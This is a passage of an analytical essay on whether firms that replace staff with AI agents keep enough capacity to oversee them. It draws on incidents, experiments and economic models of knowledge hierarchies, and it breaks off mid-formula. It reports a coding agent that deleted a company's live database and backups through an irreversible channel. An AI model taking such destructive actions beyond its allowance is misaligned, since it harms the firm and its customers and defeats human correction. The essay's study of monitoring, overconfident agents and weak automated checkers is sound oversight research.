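# Oversight capacity in firms that replace staff with AI agents

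## What a firm's capacity to oversee AI agents consists of

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a multi-step task by itself. Firms use agents to process documents, answer customers and write software, and some have let go the employees who used to do that work. The agents still make mistakes and encounter cases they cannot resolve, so the remaining staff must respond to the agents' requests and find and correct their errors. This work is usually called human oversight, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene where its risks require it.

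A firm that replaces staff with AI agents may lose too much of its ability to oversee them. Two quantities help describe this risk precisely. Oversight capacity is the amount of the agents' work that a firm's staff can check and correct to a stated standard in a given time. Oversight load is the amount of checking, answering and correcting that the agents' work requires in the same time. Capacity depends on the standard as much as on the hours available. An insurance office that can check 2,000 claims a day for a missing signature might manage only 200 if its staff must also check whether the medical reasoning is sound.

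When the review load exceeds capacity, work goes out unchecked, is checked badly or waits. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for Australia's industry department, call this "oversight saturation" and warn that it can set in long before any failure slips through. They advise firms to set a maximum sustainable review load for each reviewer, by risk level and time period. If the load exceeds that limit, the firm should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Few firms could do this without measuring first, so Reid and colleagues also list what to track, including how long items have waited for approval, how long reviewers spend on each item and what share of planted errors they catch.

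Load also includes work done before an agent finishes. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the authors also work. The developers set limits before an agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. The sample is small and made up of heavy users at well-resourced firms, so it cannot show how common each practice is. But all four take up the same people's time, so a firm that counts only the final review will underestimate its load.

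### Exception handling, monitoring and correction

Oversight covers three activities, and a firm can be good at one and poor at another. Exception handling means solving problems that a worker or an agent has recognised as too hard and passed upward, a process economists have modelled formally. Monitoring means looking for errors in work that nobody has flagged. Correction means stopping, repairing or taking over work that someone has found to be wrong.

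Waymo's driverless taxis had trouble with exception handling on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened nearly a third of San Francisco. The cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation spiked, a backlog formed and some cars waited in streets that were already jammed. The cars recognised their doubtful cases, but there were too few people to answer them in time. Waymo did have a working means of correcting the fleet as a whole, since it could order its cars to pull over and park. It was less able to deal with individual stranded cars. At a later hearing, summarised by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), the company and city officials agreed that firefighters and other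 first responders had to move disabled vehicles too often.

At the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, nothing was flagged upward before the firm filed a motion in a Manhattan bankruptcy court with citations that an AI tool had made up. In an April 2026 letter quoted in Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*, the firm admitted that its lawyers had not followed its rules on the use of AI and that its separate procedure for reviewing citations had missed the errors. After opposing lawyers found them, the firm produced a three-page list of the mistakes, according to ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*. So the firm had people able to identify the errors, but they had not done so before the motion was filed.

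PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, had the opposite problem, an error that was easy to notice but hard to undo. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that a coding agent deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds. The hosting company, Railway, allowed 48 hours to reverse deletions made through its dashboard, but the agent used a channel that carried out deletions immediately, with no option to undo them. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* put the outage at 30 hours. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to the channel the agent had used, as Abdelwahab explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The change increased its customers' capacity to correct errors without requiring more staff.

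An experiment separates the activities more cleanly than the incidents can. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code failed the supplied tests, and participants readily saw that something was wrong. In others the code passed the tests but contained a defect. Participants repaired only 28 of these 71 silent defects, although in 65 of the 71 tasks they did some checking beyond the tests they had to run. The route from looking to repairing leaked at each step:

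- in 35 tasks, a check aimed at the task's requirements produced evidence that could expose the defect;
- in 30 of those, the participant understood the evidence;
- in 26 of those, the participant also fixed the code (reading and editing the code, without a targeted test, accounts for the other two repairs).

Most of the loss was in monitoring, because it came before anyone had recognised an error. In four cases, only correction failed. The percentages depend on the defects the researchers planted, since success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The order of the steps should still apply to other kinds of work.

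### What does not count as capacity

Headcount is the easiest figure to find, but it is a poor guide to oversight capacity because employees can differ widely in how much time they spend checking work and how much they catch in that time. In the experiment, the seven advanced programmers repaired 57% of their silent defects, while the six beginners repaired 17%. The groups are too small for the exact gap to mean much, but it is unsurprising that the advanced programmers did better.

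Span of control, the number of workers or agents one supervisor is responsible for, is a partial measure of oversight capacity. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) asks how many agents one expert can oversee before getting tired or missing too many mistakes. The answer depends on how much work each agent does, which varies far more than it does among people. Clerks each handle roughly the same number of claims, but a firm can run the same software as one agent or as fifty, and a supervisor of ten agents may face 200 decisions a day or 20,000. Span is therefore informative only when reported with the amount and difficulty of the work being supervised.

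Making a manager formally accountable for an agent's work adds no oversight capacity if the manager lacks time, information, skill or authority. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns of an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets a stricter test, under which an overseer is effective if and only if he or she has the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and the intention to do the job properly. A surplus of one does not make up for the absence of another, and a reviewer with eight free hours still cannot oversee an agent effectively without the authority to stop it.

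Reviewers need enough time to judge each decision, as a dispute over health insurance illustrates. It concerns a claims algorithm called PxDx, not an AI agent. ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, as InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* recounts. Patients sued, and Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) described their allegation that one medical director had rejected 60,000 claims in a month, which would take 20 hours at 1.2 seconds a claim. If the allegations are right, a doctor was accountable for every denial, but almost none of the denials were actually reviewed. Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory". Courthouse News reported that a federal judge let part of the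 case go ahead in view of Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care. The case was still open in August 2026, when a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) left two named plaintiffs.

### A claims office before and after

Suppose an insurance office has 100 clerks and 10 supervisors and handles 2,000 claims a day. Clerks spend 10% of an eight-hour day checking one another's work, which comes to 80 hours in total. Supervisors spend half their day checking, which adds 40. The office has 120 hours of checking a day, or 3.6 minutes a claim. Then agents take over the claims and 13 people remain. If those 13 do nothing but check, they supply 104 hours a day.

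| | Before | Agents, same output | Agents, output doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 110 | 13 | 13 |
| Claims a day | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Hours of checking a day | 120 | 104 | 104 |
| Minutes of checking per claim | 3.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Share of claims that could get a six-minute check | 60% | 52% | 26% |

Headcount fell by 88%, but checking time per claim fell by only 13% at the old output. Fifteen full-time checkers would have kept it unchanged. Oversight capacity depends on the ratio of people to output and on how those people spend their time.

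The table's figures depend heavily on the assumption that the 13 do nothing but check. Suppose the agents pass one claim in twenty to a person, who spends 20 minutes on it. Those claims would take 33 staff hours a day and leave about 2.1 minutes a claim for monitoring, before anyone has repaired an error or trained a colleague. The table also measures only time. It doesn't show whether the remaining staff find as much in a minute as a clerk who handled such claims all day, or whether the agents' claims need more or less checking than the clerks' did.

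### When a cut has gone too far

A firm can lose some oversight capacity and still have enough. Some errors cost less than the staff time needed to find them, and a firm that checked everything would have little reason to use agents. Judging whether a firm has gone too far therefore requires a threshold, and there are two reasonable ones.

Let *c* be the cost of one more hour of checking, *b* the losses that hour would save the firm, and *x* the losses it would save everybody else. A firm has cut checking too far for its own good when *b* is greater than *c*, and too far for society when *b* + *x* is greater than *c*. When *c* is between *b* and *b* + *x*, the firm is better off skipping the hour, but other people bear losses of *x* as a result.

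A firm's errors can harm people outside it, and only part of that harm reaches the firm's accounts. SFCTA reported that during the San Francisco power cut, at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, holding up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. In insurance, Axios reported that appeals overturned around 80% of the Cigna denials that customers contested, but if a patient doesn't appeal a wrong denial, the patient bears the loss and the insurer keeps the money.

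### The argument in six premises

The case for thinking that firms will cut too far runs as follows.

1. Departing staff checked and corrected work as well as producing it. In the claims office, the clerks supplied two thirds of the checking.
2. The oversight load falls more slowly than headcount. The agents go on producing work, perhaps more than before, and somebody still has to answer for it. Reid and colleagues name agent output beyond the reach of human review as a principal driver of saturation.
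3. One person's attention does not stretch to match. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats a supervisor's attention as the scarce resource: detailed supervision may be feasible with one agent and is not with hundreds.
4. Automated checks do not fill the gap. An AI system that grades an agent's work may, for instance, make the same errors as the agent.
5. Firms do not renew the skill to correct. People learn to spot a bad claim or a bad piece of code largely by handling many of them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI wears away the very abilities that oversight needs, an updated form of the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that automation leaves its operators least prepared when they have to step in.
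6. Firms lack reason to put this right. Oversight costs money, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that it can undermine the main selling point of agents, which is that they work without supervision.

The premises about departing staff, load and attention together imply a shortfall, because capacity leaves with the staff, most of the load stays, and the remaining staff cannot cover the difference by concentrating harder. If automated checks could do the work instead, human capacity might shrink a lot without harm. If firms kept people skilled enough to correct the agents, a shortfall could be temporary, because a firm that had cut too many staff could move people back into checking. The premise about incentives addresses the most natural objection, that a company losing money to its agents' errors will notice and hire. The premise can hold because managers misjudge the losses, which harms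 the firm, or because the losses fall on outsiders, in which case the firm may be doing quite well.

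## How knowledge hierarchies assign problems, workers and experts

Economists' standard model of exception handling describes the firm as a knowledge hierarchy, in which less knowledgeable workers do the routine work and pass hard problems to experts. The model gives a serious reason to doubt that firms will cut oversight too far. Workers who know more ask for help less often, so each expert can serve more of them. A firm may therefore keep fewer experts because there are fewer questions for them to answer.

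### Why workers try first

Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, started from a few facts about work. Nobody knows how hard a production problem is until someone has tried to solve it. People can learn to solve more kinds of problem, but learning takes effort, and they seldom get to use the solution to a rare one. They can ask a colleague instead, but that takes the colleague's time, and it is hard to find out in advance which colleague knows the answer.

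Under these conditions, firms benefit from dividing problems by how common they are. Production workers learn to solve the common or easy ones, and they try every task first. They pass the problems they can't handle to solvers, who have learned the rarer and harder solutions. A hospital works this way when junior doctors see the patients and call a specialist for difficult cases. The firm saves solvers' time because they work only on problems that production workers couldn't solve. It also saves on training, since one solver's expensive knowledge serves a whole team.

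In Garicano's model people are alike until they train, so it doesn't matter who becomes a solver. In *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2006) let people differ in skill and choose whom to work with. The more skilled then become solvers, and the best solvers team up with the best workers, because a solver whose workers rarely get stuck can help more of them. Hierarchies also widen the gaps between people. Compared with people working alone, low-skilled workers learn less and earn relatively less, since they can ask for what they don't know. Having workers learn less looks less attractive to a firm that later needs some of them to become experts.

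### How many workers one solver can serve

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) uses a simpler version in which knowledge is fixed and firms have at most two layers. Each person has knowledge *z*, a number between 0 and 1. Each task brings a problem whose difficulty is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a person solves it if *z* exceeds the difficulty. A person working alone therefore solves a share *z* of problems and fails the remaining 1 − *z*. Only solved problems produce output, one unit each.

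A worker who fails can ask the solver. Each request uses up a share *h* of the solver's working time, the helping cost, whether or not the solver turns out to know the answer. If every worker attempts one task in the period, *n* workers send up *n*(1 − *z*) requests, which take *hn*(1 − *z*) of the solver's time. The firm hires workers until that time is full:

*n* = 1 / (*h*(1 − *z*))

Suppose *h* is 0.1, or 48 minutes of an eight-hour day, and the solver can handle 98% of all problems.

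| Share a worker solves alone (*z*) | Workers per solver (*n*) | Requests to the solver | Output without the solver's help | Output with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 19.6 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 98 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 10 | 190 | 196 |

The solver answers ten requests a day in every row. A person who supervises 200 good workers is therefore no busier than one who supervises 20 mediocre ones, so a tenfold rise in the span of control doesn't necessarily mean that workers are neglected.

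The requests do get harder as workers handle more problems themselves, though. The solver can answer 96% of the requests from workers at 0.5, who pass up many middling problems, but only 60% of those from workers at 0.95, who pass up just the hardest 5%. The formula still uses 48 minutes for every request. If the harder requests took twice as long, one solver could serve 100 workers at 0.95 instead of 200.

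The formula also defines a worker as someone who attempts one task in the period, so the 200 workers in the last row could be 20 AI agents that each attempt ten tasks.

### Five kinds of firm

Ide and Talamàs then add AI. Firms rent computing power and turn it into agents that all have the same knowledge, *z*<sub>AI</sub>. In their main case the agents are autonomous, which means that they can take on tasks themselves as well as advise people. That allows five kinds of firm, where *s* is the knowledge of a human solver:

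| Firm | Who tries the task | Who helps | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | One person | Nobody | *z* |
| Agent alone | One AI agent | Nobody | *z*<sub>AI</sub> |
| All-human hierarchy | *n*(*z*) people | A person | *n*(*z*) × *s* |
| Bottom-automated firm | *n*(*z*<sub>AI</sub>) AI agents | A person | *n*(*z*<sub>AI</sub>) × *s* |
| Top-automated firm | *n*(*z*) people | An AI agent | *n*(*z*) × *z*<sub>AI</sub> |

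The bottom-automated firm resembles a company that replaces its clerks or programmers with agents. No firm uses AI in both layers, because a second agent with exactly the same knowledge could not solve a problem that the first could not.

That result depends on all agents being equally knowledgeable and on help consisting only of knowledge. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) uses a different model, in which AI agents can form their own firms and the results depend on both how competent agents are and how well they coordinate. More competent AI can at first make firms smaller, because human managers can do more with agents. Large AI-heavy firms appear only once agents coordinate much better than they do now. The human solver at the top therefore follows from Ide and Talamàs's assumptions, though it probably describes most firms today fairly well.

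### Who moves into problem solving, and who gains

The effect of autonomous AI on people depends on whose knowledge it matches. Ide and Talamàs call AI "basic" if it matches people who were workers before it arrived, and "advanced" if it matches people who were solvers. In their illustration, people's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and *h* is 0.5, so AI with knowledge of 0.425 is basic and AI with knowledge of 0.85 is advanced.

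Basic AI supplies cheap routine labour, which raises demand for people who can solve the problems it cannot. The most knowledgeable workers therefore become solvers, and the best existing solvers switch to helping AI agents. The remaining human workers get help from less knowledgeable solvers than before, so they produce less.

Advanced AI instead moves the weakest problem solvers back to routine work, and the least knowledgeable workers take their questions to AI. Fewer people handle exceptions, and those who still do have wider spans of control.

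Total labour income rises in both cases, but unevenly. People who know exactly as much as the AI always lose, since an agent can do the same work for a rent equal to what it would produce alone. The most knowledgeable people gain as long as helping takes little enough time and the AI cannot solve every problem, because they can apply their expertise to a large, inexpensive team. The least knowledgeable gain only if the AI is good enough, either because they keep a larger share of what their firm produces or because AI gives them better help.

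An expert's gain can shrink as the agents improve, even while the expert's span grows, because better agents leave less for the expert to add. In a bottom-automated firm, the expert earns the value of the extra problems he or she solves. By the figures in the first table, that value falls from 9.6 units of output with agents at 0.5 to 6 units with agents at 0.95.

Nobody is out of work in these results, because Ide and Talamàs assume more tasks than people and agents together can attempt. If computing power instead exceeds the supply of tasks, they find that everyone less knowledgeable than the AI becomes unemployed, while the most knowledgeable people specialise in the problems it cannot solve. Garicano (2025) emphasised this difference in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*. While tasks are plentiful, human solvers' time is the scarce input, and firms pair even very strong AI with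 people. Once computing power is so plentiful that it costs nothing, autonomous AI that surpasses nearly everybody leaves people with almost nothing to contribute. A firm that dismisses staff for lack of work is closer to this second case, so it would be unwise to count on the displaced clerks becoming solvers.

### Why autonomy raises output

Technical limits or regulation restrict some AI to giving advice. In the model, a person must then attempt every task, and AI can help only when that person gets stuck. This eliminates the two kinds of firm in which agents do the work.

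The least knowledgeable people gain most from non-autonomous AI. *Introducing AI Agents*, Balsinde's summary of a talk by Talamàs, describes them as "those who get stuck a lot". The AI helps them without competing for their jobs, and it is cheap because it has no other use. The most knowledgeable people do better with autonomous AI, which can do routine work for them.

Total output is higher with autonomy because there is more computing power than people need for advice. Autonomous agents use the surplus for tasks of their own, while an advice-only rule leaves it idle. This result doesn't depend on autonomous agents doing better work. The comparison counts the tasks they solve but subtracts nothing for the ones they get wrong, so it leaves out the resources needed to find and repair errors.

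### Why no shortage of oversight appears

A shortage of solvers cannot last in this model, because scarcity raises their pay and draws more people into solving. Firms assign each solver exactly as many workers as the solver has time to help. Ide and Talamàs prove that this outcome maximizes total output given the available people and computing power, so in the model a firm that moves from 20 workers per solver to 200 has made the right choice.

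The insurance office that replaced its clerks with agents kept 13 staff. The claims its agents passed up to them took about 33 staff hours a day, which five people could supply. By the logic of a knowledge hierarchy, the office should have cut the other eight as well, because they would spend their days checking claims that the agents had treated as correctly settled, and that logic gives such checking no value.

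Checking workers' answers has no value in a knowledge hierarchy model because of what the model assumes. Workers always know when they have failed, an unsolved problem costs the firm only the output it would have yielded, and solvers never tire, so the last answer of the day takes as long and is as good as the first. These simplifications are reasonable in a model built to explain wages and team size, but much less so for an agent that confidently returns a wrong answer.

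### Agents that do not know they have failed

If an agent recognises only a share *q* of its failures, it sends up *q*(1 − *z*) requests per task instead of 1 − *z*, and the span that fills a solver's day becomes *n* = 1/(*hq*(1 − *z*)). With *z* at 0.95 and *h* at 0.1 again, a solver serves 200 agents if they recognise every failure, and sees all ten failures. If they recognise half, the solver can serve 400 agents, which fail 20 times, and ten of those failures go out as finished work. If they recognise one failure in ten, the span rises to 2,000 and 90 failures go out, and if they recognise none, they send no requests and take up none of the solver's time.

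A firm that uses the formula to set spans by how busy its experts are will therefore give the widest spans to the agents that are worst at noticing their own mistakes, and its experts will feel no extra strain.

Evidence from early 2026 suggests that *q* was then well below one. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues had coding agents attempt 100 hard programming tasks. A second agent built on the same model then read each solution and estimated the chance that it was right. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the average estimate was 73%, but the success rate was 35%. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

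Under this ordinary review, 72% of the failed attempts received an estimate of at least 70%. A firm that sent people only the work rated below that mark would have caught 28% of the failures. Telling the reviewing agent to hunt for bugs cut the share of failures rated 70% or higher to 45%, but part of that improvement came from lower estimates overall. The GPT model's estimates fell about as much on correct code as on wrong code, so a firm using it would have caught more failures mainly by sending its experts more work, both correct and wrong.

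Agents can also fail to notice that they lack information. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each of a set of programming and database tasks. Agents could get a missing fact by asking a simulated colleague the right question. They solved 75–89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts when given all the facts from the start, but only 4–24% when they had to judge for themselves what to ask. The drop should be smaller in ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately chose facts that an agent could neither guess nor look up. But the agents mostly did not use the help available to them, which is behaviour that a knowledge hierarchy rules out.

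The same experiment shows why a firm learns so little from counting requests. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the missing facts, and only 54% of its questions were relevant. Irrelevant questions also take up a solver's time. If 200 agents at 0.95 miss half of their ten failures and ask one irrelevant question for every useful one, their solver receives ten requests, the same number as from 200 agents with perfect judgement, but five failures go unreported.

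Stronger models have since replaced all those that Kaddour and Trinh tested, and developers can improve a model's ability to recognise failure. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask better questions, and it also solved more tasks, including kinds it had not trained on. So *q* may well rise, but a firm still needs to know its value before relying on the formula. The firm cannot learn *q* from the requests its agents send, so it has to examine a sample of the work they did not flag.

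Adding a second agent does not automatically solve the problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where errors enter long tasks, identified 44 runs in which a checking step approved something it should have stopped. Its results fit earlier reports that a checker with the same information as the worker adds little, much as an AI solver adds nothing above an AI worker in Ide and Talamàs's model. Checking was more useful when it included evidence that the working agent had not read. A second agent can therefore contribute more than knowledge, and the missing sixth kind of firm may have some use in monitoring even if it has none in exception handling.

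### What a wrong answer costs

An agent that returns a wrong answer may do more harm than a worker who gives up and produces nothing, because other people act on the answer. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies failures in dealings between people and agents, and in 152 of its 695 cases nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people. In one of these, an academic outside the firm found the errors after publication. Because these are collected failures, they do not show how often agents fail, but they are evidence that the loss often reaches beyond the task.

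Suppose each undetected wrong answer loses *L* times the value of a correct one. Agents that get 95% of tasks right and recognise half their failures, helped by a solver who can fix everything they pass up, deliver 97.5 correct answers and 2.5 wrong ones in every 100. The work is then worth 97.5 − 2.5*L*, before the costs of the agents and the solver. The wrong answers hardly matter if *L* is 1, but they cancel the value of all the correct ones if *L* is 39. *L* is probably close to 1 for a badly worded summary and is far above 39 for the deletion of PocketOS's database.

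This changes the comparison between autonomous AI and AI that only advises. Autonomous AI still uses idle computing power, but each extra task can now cause a loss as well as produce output. Autonomy remains worthwhile where *L* is small or failures are easy to recognise. Otherwise, the higher output in Ide and Talamàs's result could disappear. A person may also follow wrong advice, so a fair comparison would need the error rates of both arrangements.

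### Solvers who tire and questions that wait

The formula assumes that the solver works every minute of the day with no loss of quality. Tomašev and colleagues, drawing on research on human organisations, add that the best span depends on how much a firm values reliability compared with cost. The formula, 1/(*h*(1 − *z*)), has no term for reliability. A higher *h* could represent a tired solver taking longer to answer, but the formula would not capture worse answers.

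Even a tireless expert cannot be fully booked if questions arrive irregularly. In the simplest queueing model, an expert who needs 48 minutes per answer and is busy 80% of the time returns an answer after four working hours on average. At 95% the delay is 16 hours, and at 100% the queue grows without limit. With agents at 0.95, the expert reaches those levels with 160, 190 and 200 agents.

Wide spans also make a firm vulnerable to sudden drops in agent performance. If an unfamiliar product or a change in the law reduces the share of problems that 200 agents can solve themselves from 0.95 to 0.90 for a day, their requests double from ten to twenty, and the solver has time for only half of them. Waymo had a similar surge in requests from its cars when the traffic lights went out in San Francisco. To handle such days, a firm needs spare expert time on ordinary days, which looks like waste under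 the formula.

Better scheduling can recover some of the lost time. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) modelled several agents that share one person, who is only occasionally available and answers one question at a time. An agent can wait for an answer, carry on with other parts of its task or search old records for the missing fact. They found that no rule for ranking each agent's question separately is always best, because every question delays the others. Their method, which estimates those delays for each pair of tasks, lowered costs by 18–31% on average compared with three common rules in simulated cases. It too assumes that the agent knows what it is missing and that the person's answers are right.

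Wang and colleagues also mention a practice that makes requests for help an unreliable measure of need. The restaurant-booking company OpenTable has customer-service agents that follow rules for when to pass a case to a person, and the company can adjust the thresholds when staff are short. This sensibly protects customers with urgent problems from a long queue. But it also means that a firm with too few experts can eliminate the queue by having its agents pass on fewer cases, even though the agents fail as often as before.

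## Hierarchies in which agents make errors that someone must find

In a standard knowledge hierarchy, nobody gains by checking finished work, because workers always know when they have failed. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) keeps the hierarchy but drops that assumption for AI. In its model, AI sometimes returns a wrong answer that looks right, and only a person who knows the subject can tell that it is wrong. Finding these errors takes staff time, and the March 2026 version of the model shows how much a firm needs as AI takes over more of its tasks.

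### Checking as part of the workload

Before AI, the firm works much as in Ide and Talamàs's model. Here *z* is a worker's knowledge and *h* is the helping cost, which Xu and colleagues write as *t*<sub>c</sub>. The firm faces one problem per unit of time. Its experts can solve every problem, and it needs *h*(1 − *z*) experts per worker.

Ide and Talamàs take people's knowledge as given, whereas here the firm chooses how much its workers know. People who know more ask fewer questions but cost more. A person with knowledge *z* earns *w* + ½*kz*², where *w* is the price of anyone's time and *k* sets the premium for knowledge.

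AI then takes over every task up to difficulty *r* and gets a share *e* of them wrong. Nobody can see which ones without looking, so workers check every output, which takes time *t*<sub>v</sub>, and redo the wrong ones, which takes *t*<sub>r</sub>. Both are fractions of the time needed to do the task by hand. The worker time needed per problem is

(1 − *r*) + (*t*<sub>v</sub> + *e* *t*<sub>r</sub>)*r*

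The first part is the time people spend on tasks too hard for the AI. The second is the time they spend checking and redoing the AI's work.

Xu and colleagues assume that *t*<sub>v</sub> + *t*<sub>r</sub> is greater than 1, so a wrong answer costs more staff time than doing the task by hand from the start. AI can still pay, because most of its answers need only the check. It saves worker time whenever

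*e* < (1 − *t*<sub>v</sub>) / *t*<sub>r</sub>

This is also the condition for adopting the AI if it does only tasks that the firm's workers could already do. The condition is stricter for more capable AI, because the people who check it need at least as much knowledge as it has (*z* ≥ *r*). Someone who couldn't have solved a problem can't tell whether the AI's solution is right. A firm that automates harder tasks must therefore hire more expensive people to check the work.

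With *t*<sub>v</sub> at 0.4 and *t*<sub>r</sub> at 0.8, the firm would adopt AI for its easier tasks at error rates of up to 75%. For AI that does 80% of all tasks, the limit is 56%. Few managers would accept such high error rates. These limits follow from the assumption that a check finds every error, so the firm loses only time when one occurs.

### Why spans dip before they widen

The table below uses values from one of the paper's illustrations (*k* = 0.8, *w* = 0.25, *h* = 0.5, *t*<sub>v</sub> = 0.4, *t*<sub>r</sub> = 0.8) and an error rate of 10%. Times are per problem, so 1.00 is the full time of one worker. Figures are rounded.

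| | Before AI | AI does 40% of tasks | AI does 80% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing tasks by hand | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Checking the AI's output | 0 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Redoing wrong output | 0 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| All worker time | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Expert time | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Total human time | 1.30 | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Knowledge of each worker (*z*) | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Workers per expert | 3.4 | 3.3 | 5.8 |

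The AI first takes the easy tasks, which workers used to do without asking anyone, so handing them to AI does not reduce the number of questions experts receive. At *r* = 0.4 the firm needs 21% fewer workers but only 18% fewer experts. The span of control therefore narrows slightly, with a minimum of 3.25 at *r* = 0.36. The firm needs fewer experts only because it now hires somewhat more knowledgeable workers, which is cheaper when there are fewer of them to pay.

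Once *r* reaches about 0.58, the rule that checkers must know as much as the AI forces the firm to hire people with more knowledge than it would otherwise pay for. These people rarely need an expert's help. Between *r* = 0.4 and *r* = 0.8, the number of workers falls by another 26% and the number of experts by 59%, so the span widens to 5.8 workers per expert. It reaches 10.6 at *r* = 0.9. The span is wide because the staff are well qualified. Compared with the firm before AI, the firm at *r* = 0.8 has 42% fewer workers, who know twice as much and earn 60% more each.

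Greater reliability can have a similar effect. When the AI makes fewer errors, workers spend less time redoing its output, so the firm first saves on workers and only later on experts. Xu and colleagues also give a numerical example in which the dip and rise still appear when the error rate falls as the AI becomes more capable.

They describe this pattern as robust, but the dip in the example is only about 3%, and by their formulas it appears only if workers solved fewer than half of all problems before AI. Raising the helping cost from 0.5 to 0.8 removes it. The higher cost leads the firm to start with workers who can solve 65% of problems, and the span widens immediately, from 3.6 to 4.1 by *r* = 0.2.

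### Cutting experts too early

The stronger reason for keeping senior staff is that many questions still reach them. Suppose a firm's AI does 40% of tasks, and the firm expects it to do 80% soon. The firm cuts its experts now to the number it will need then, 10 for every 100 problems. Workers still bring the experts 49 of every 100 problems, but the remaining experts have time for only 20, so 29 go unsolved. Xu and colleagues warn that firms that flatten their hierarchies in advance risk such bottlenecks in exception handling and quality control.

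A firm could avoid the bottleneck by hiring workers at *z* = 0.8 straight away. On the figures above, it would lose about 5% of its profit, which is tolerable. Dismissing the experts while keeping workers who depend on them would cost it more.

Experts matter even more when the AI answers workers' questions and people go on doing the tasks, as in Ide and Talamàs's top-automated firm. Xu and colleagues assume that a human expert reviews all the work done on the AI's advice. Because help is so cheap, the firm hires less knowledgeable workers, who ask far more questions. With another set of the paper's values (*h* = 0.8 and *t*<sub>v</sub> = 0.3, with *k* and *w* as before) and an error rate of 10%, the workers' knowledge drops from 0.65 to 0.31 at the point where this kind of AI becomes worth using, and the firm needs 72% more experts than before. Even when the AI can answer questions up to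 difficulty 0.9, the firm needs slightly more experts than it had without AI.

Replacing staff with AI can raise or lower the demand for experts, depending on which staff the firm replaces. In firms that have agents do the routine work, the demand for experts falls, but more slowly at first than the demand for workers.

### A rule that prevents any shortage

In this model, a firm cannot have too little oversight, because people check everything, each check works, and output stays at one unit per problem whatever the AI does. Xu and colleagues justify checking everything by noting that an error could lose the firm far more than the task is worth by damaging its reputation or business relationships. But the model leaves that loss out of the firm's profit, so it doesn't test whether checking everything is worthwhile.

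The insurance office that kept 13 people shows how demanding the rule is. Its clerks used to spend 720 hours a day processing 2,000 claims, or about 22 minutes a claim. If a check takes 40% of that time, redoing a wrong claim takes 80%, and agents get one claim in ten wrong, then checking and redoing take about 346 hours a day. That is work for 43 people, and the 13 could do 30% of it. A firm in the model would employ 30 more people.

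Whether a real firm would employ people to check outputs depends on *L*, the loss from an undetected wrong answer as a multiple of a correct answer's value. For the firm at *r* = 0.8, checking an output, and redoing it if necessary, costs 0.24 of a correct answer's value in wages. If the error rate is 10%, checking everything pays once *L* exceeds 1.4. If the error rate is 1%, *L* has to exceed about 20, because each check takes just as long but checking finds a tenth as many errors. The firm therefore has the most reason to stop checking every output when its agents rarely make errors.

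A firm that keeps the rule also depends on its staff to follow it. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who decides how much to delegate to AI and how much of the result to verify. In the model, AI raises quality only if the worker checks the delegated work reliably enough, and a rational worker may still delegate so much that the institution's quality falls. The result holds under several changes to the model, including limits on the worker's time, mistaken beliefs about what the AI can do, and the option of repairing part of an output instead of redoing all of it.

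### Tasks that are cheap to automate and costly to verify

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, let firms leave work unchecked. Their argument compares two costs for each kind of task. The cost to automate is

*c*<sub>A</sub> = *i* / *K*

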